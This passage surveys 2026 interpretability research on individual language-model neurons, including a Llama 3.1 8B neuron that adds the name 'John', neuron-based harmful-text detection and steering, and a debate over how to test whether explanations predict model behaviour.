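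Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, studied how neurons affect a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects if judged by what activates it, but its effect is the same each time. An existing automated description of when it activates didn't mention John.

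The companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons chosen from their descriptions and effects are useful. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Of the four claims, the dispute is mainly about whether the structure is understandable. Cammarata's audit covers single neurons, while Hilton's objection is about the whole model. The experiments by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap add good evidence that models use the neurons in question. Neither side relies on groups being separated, and Potts's objection doesn't depend on information being missing from the activations. One can accept that the neurons are readable and still agree with Potts that the hard part remains.

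The results may also depend on which texts are used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, calls for tests on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. To apply this standard to people, researchers could give one group the neuron descriptions and the prompt, give another group only the prompt, and ask both what the model will answer.
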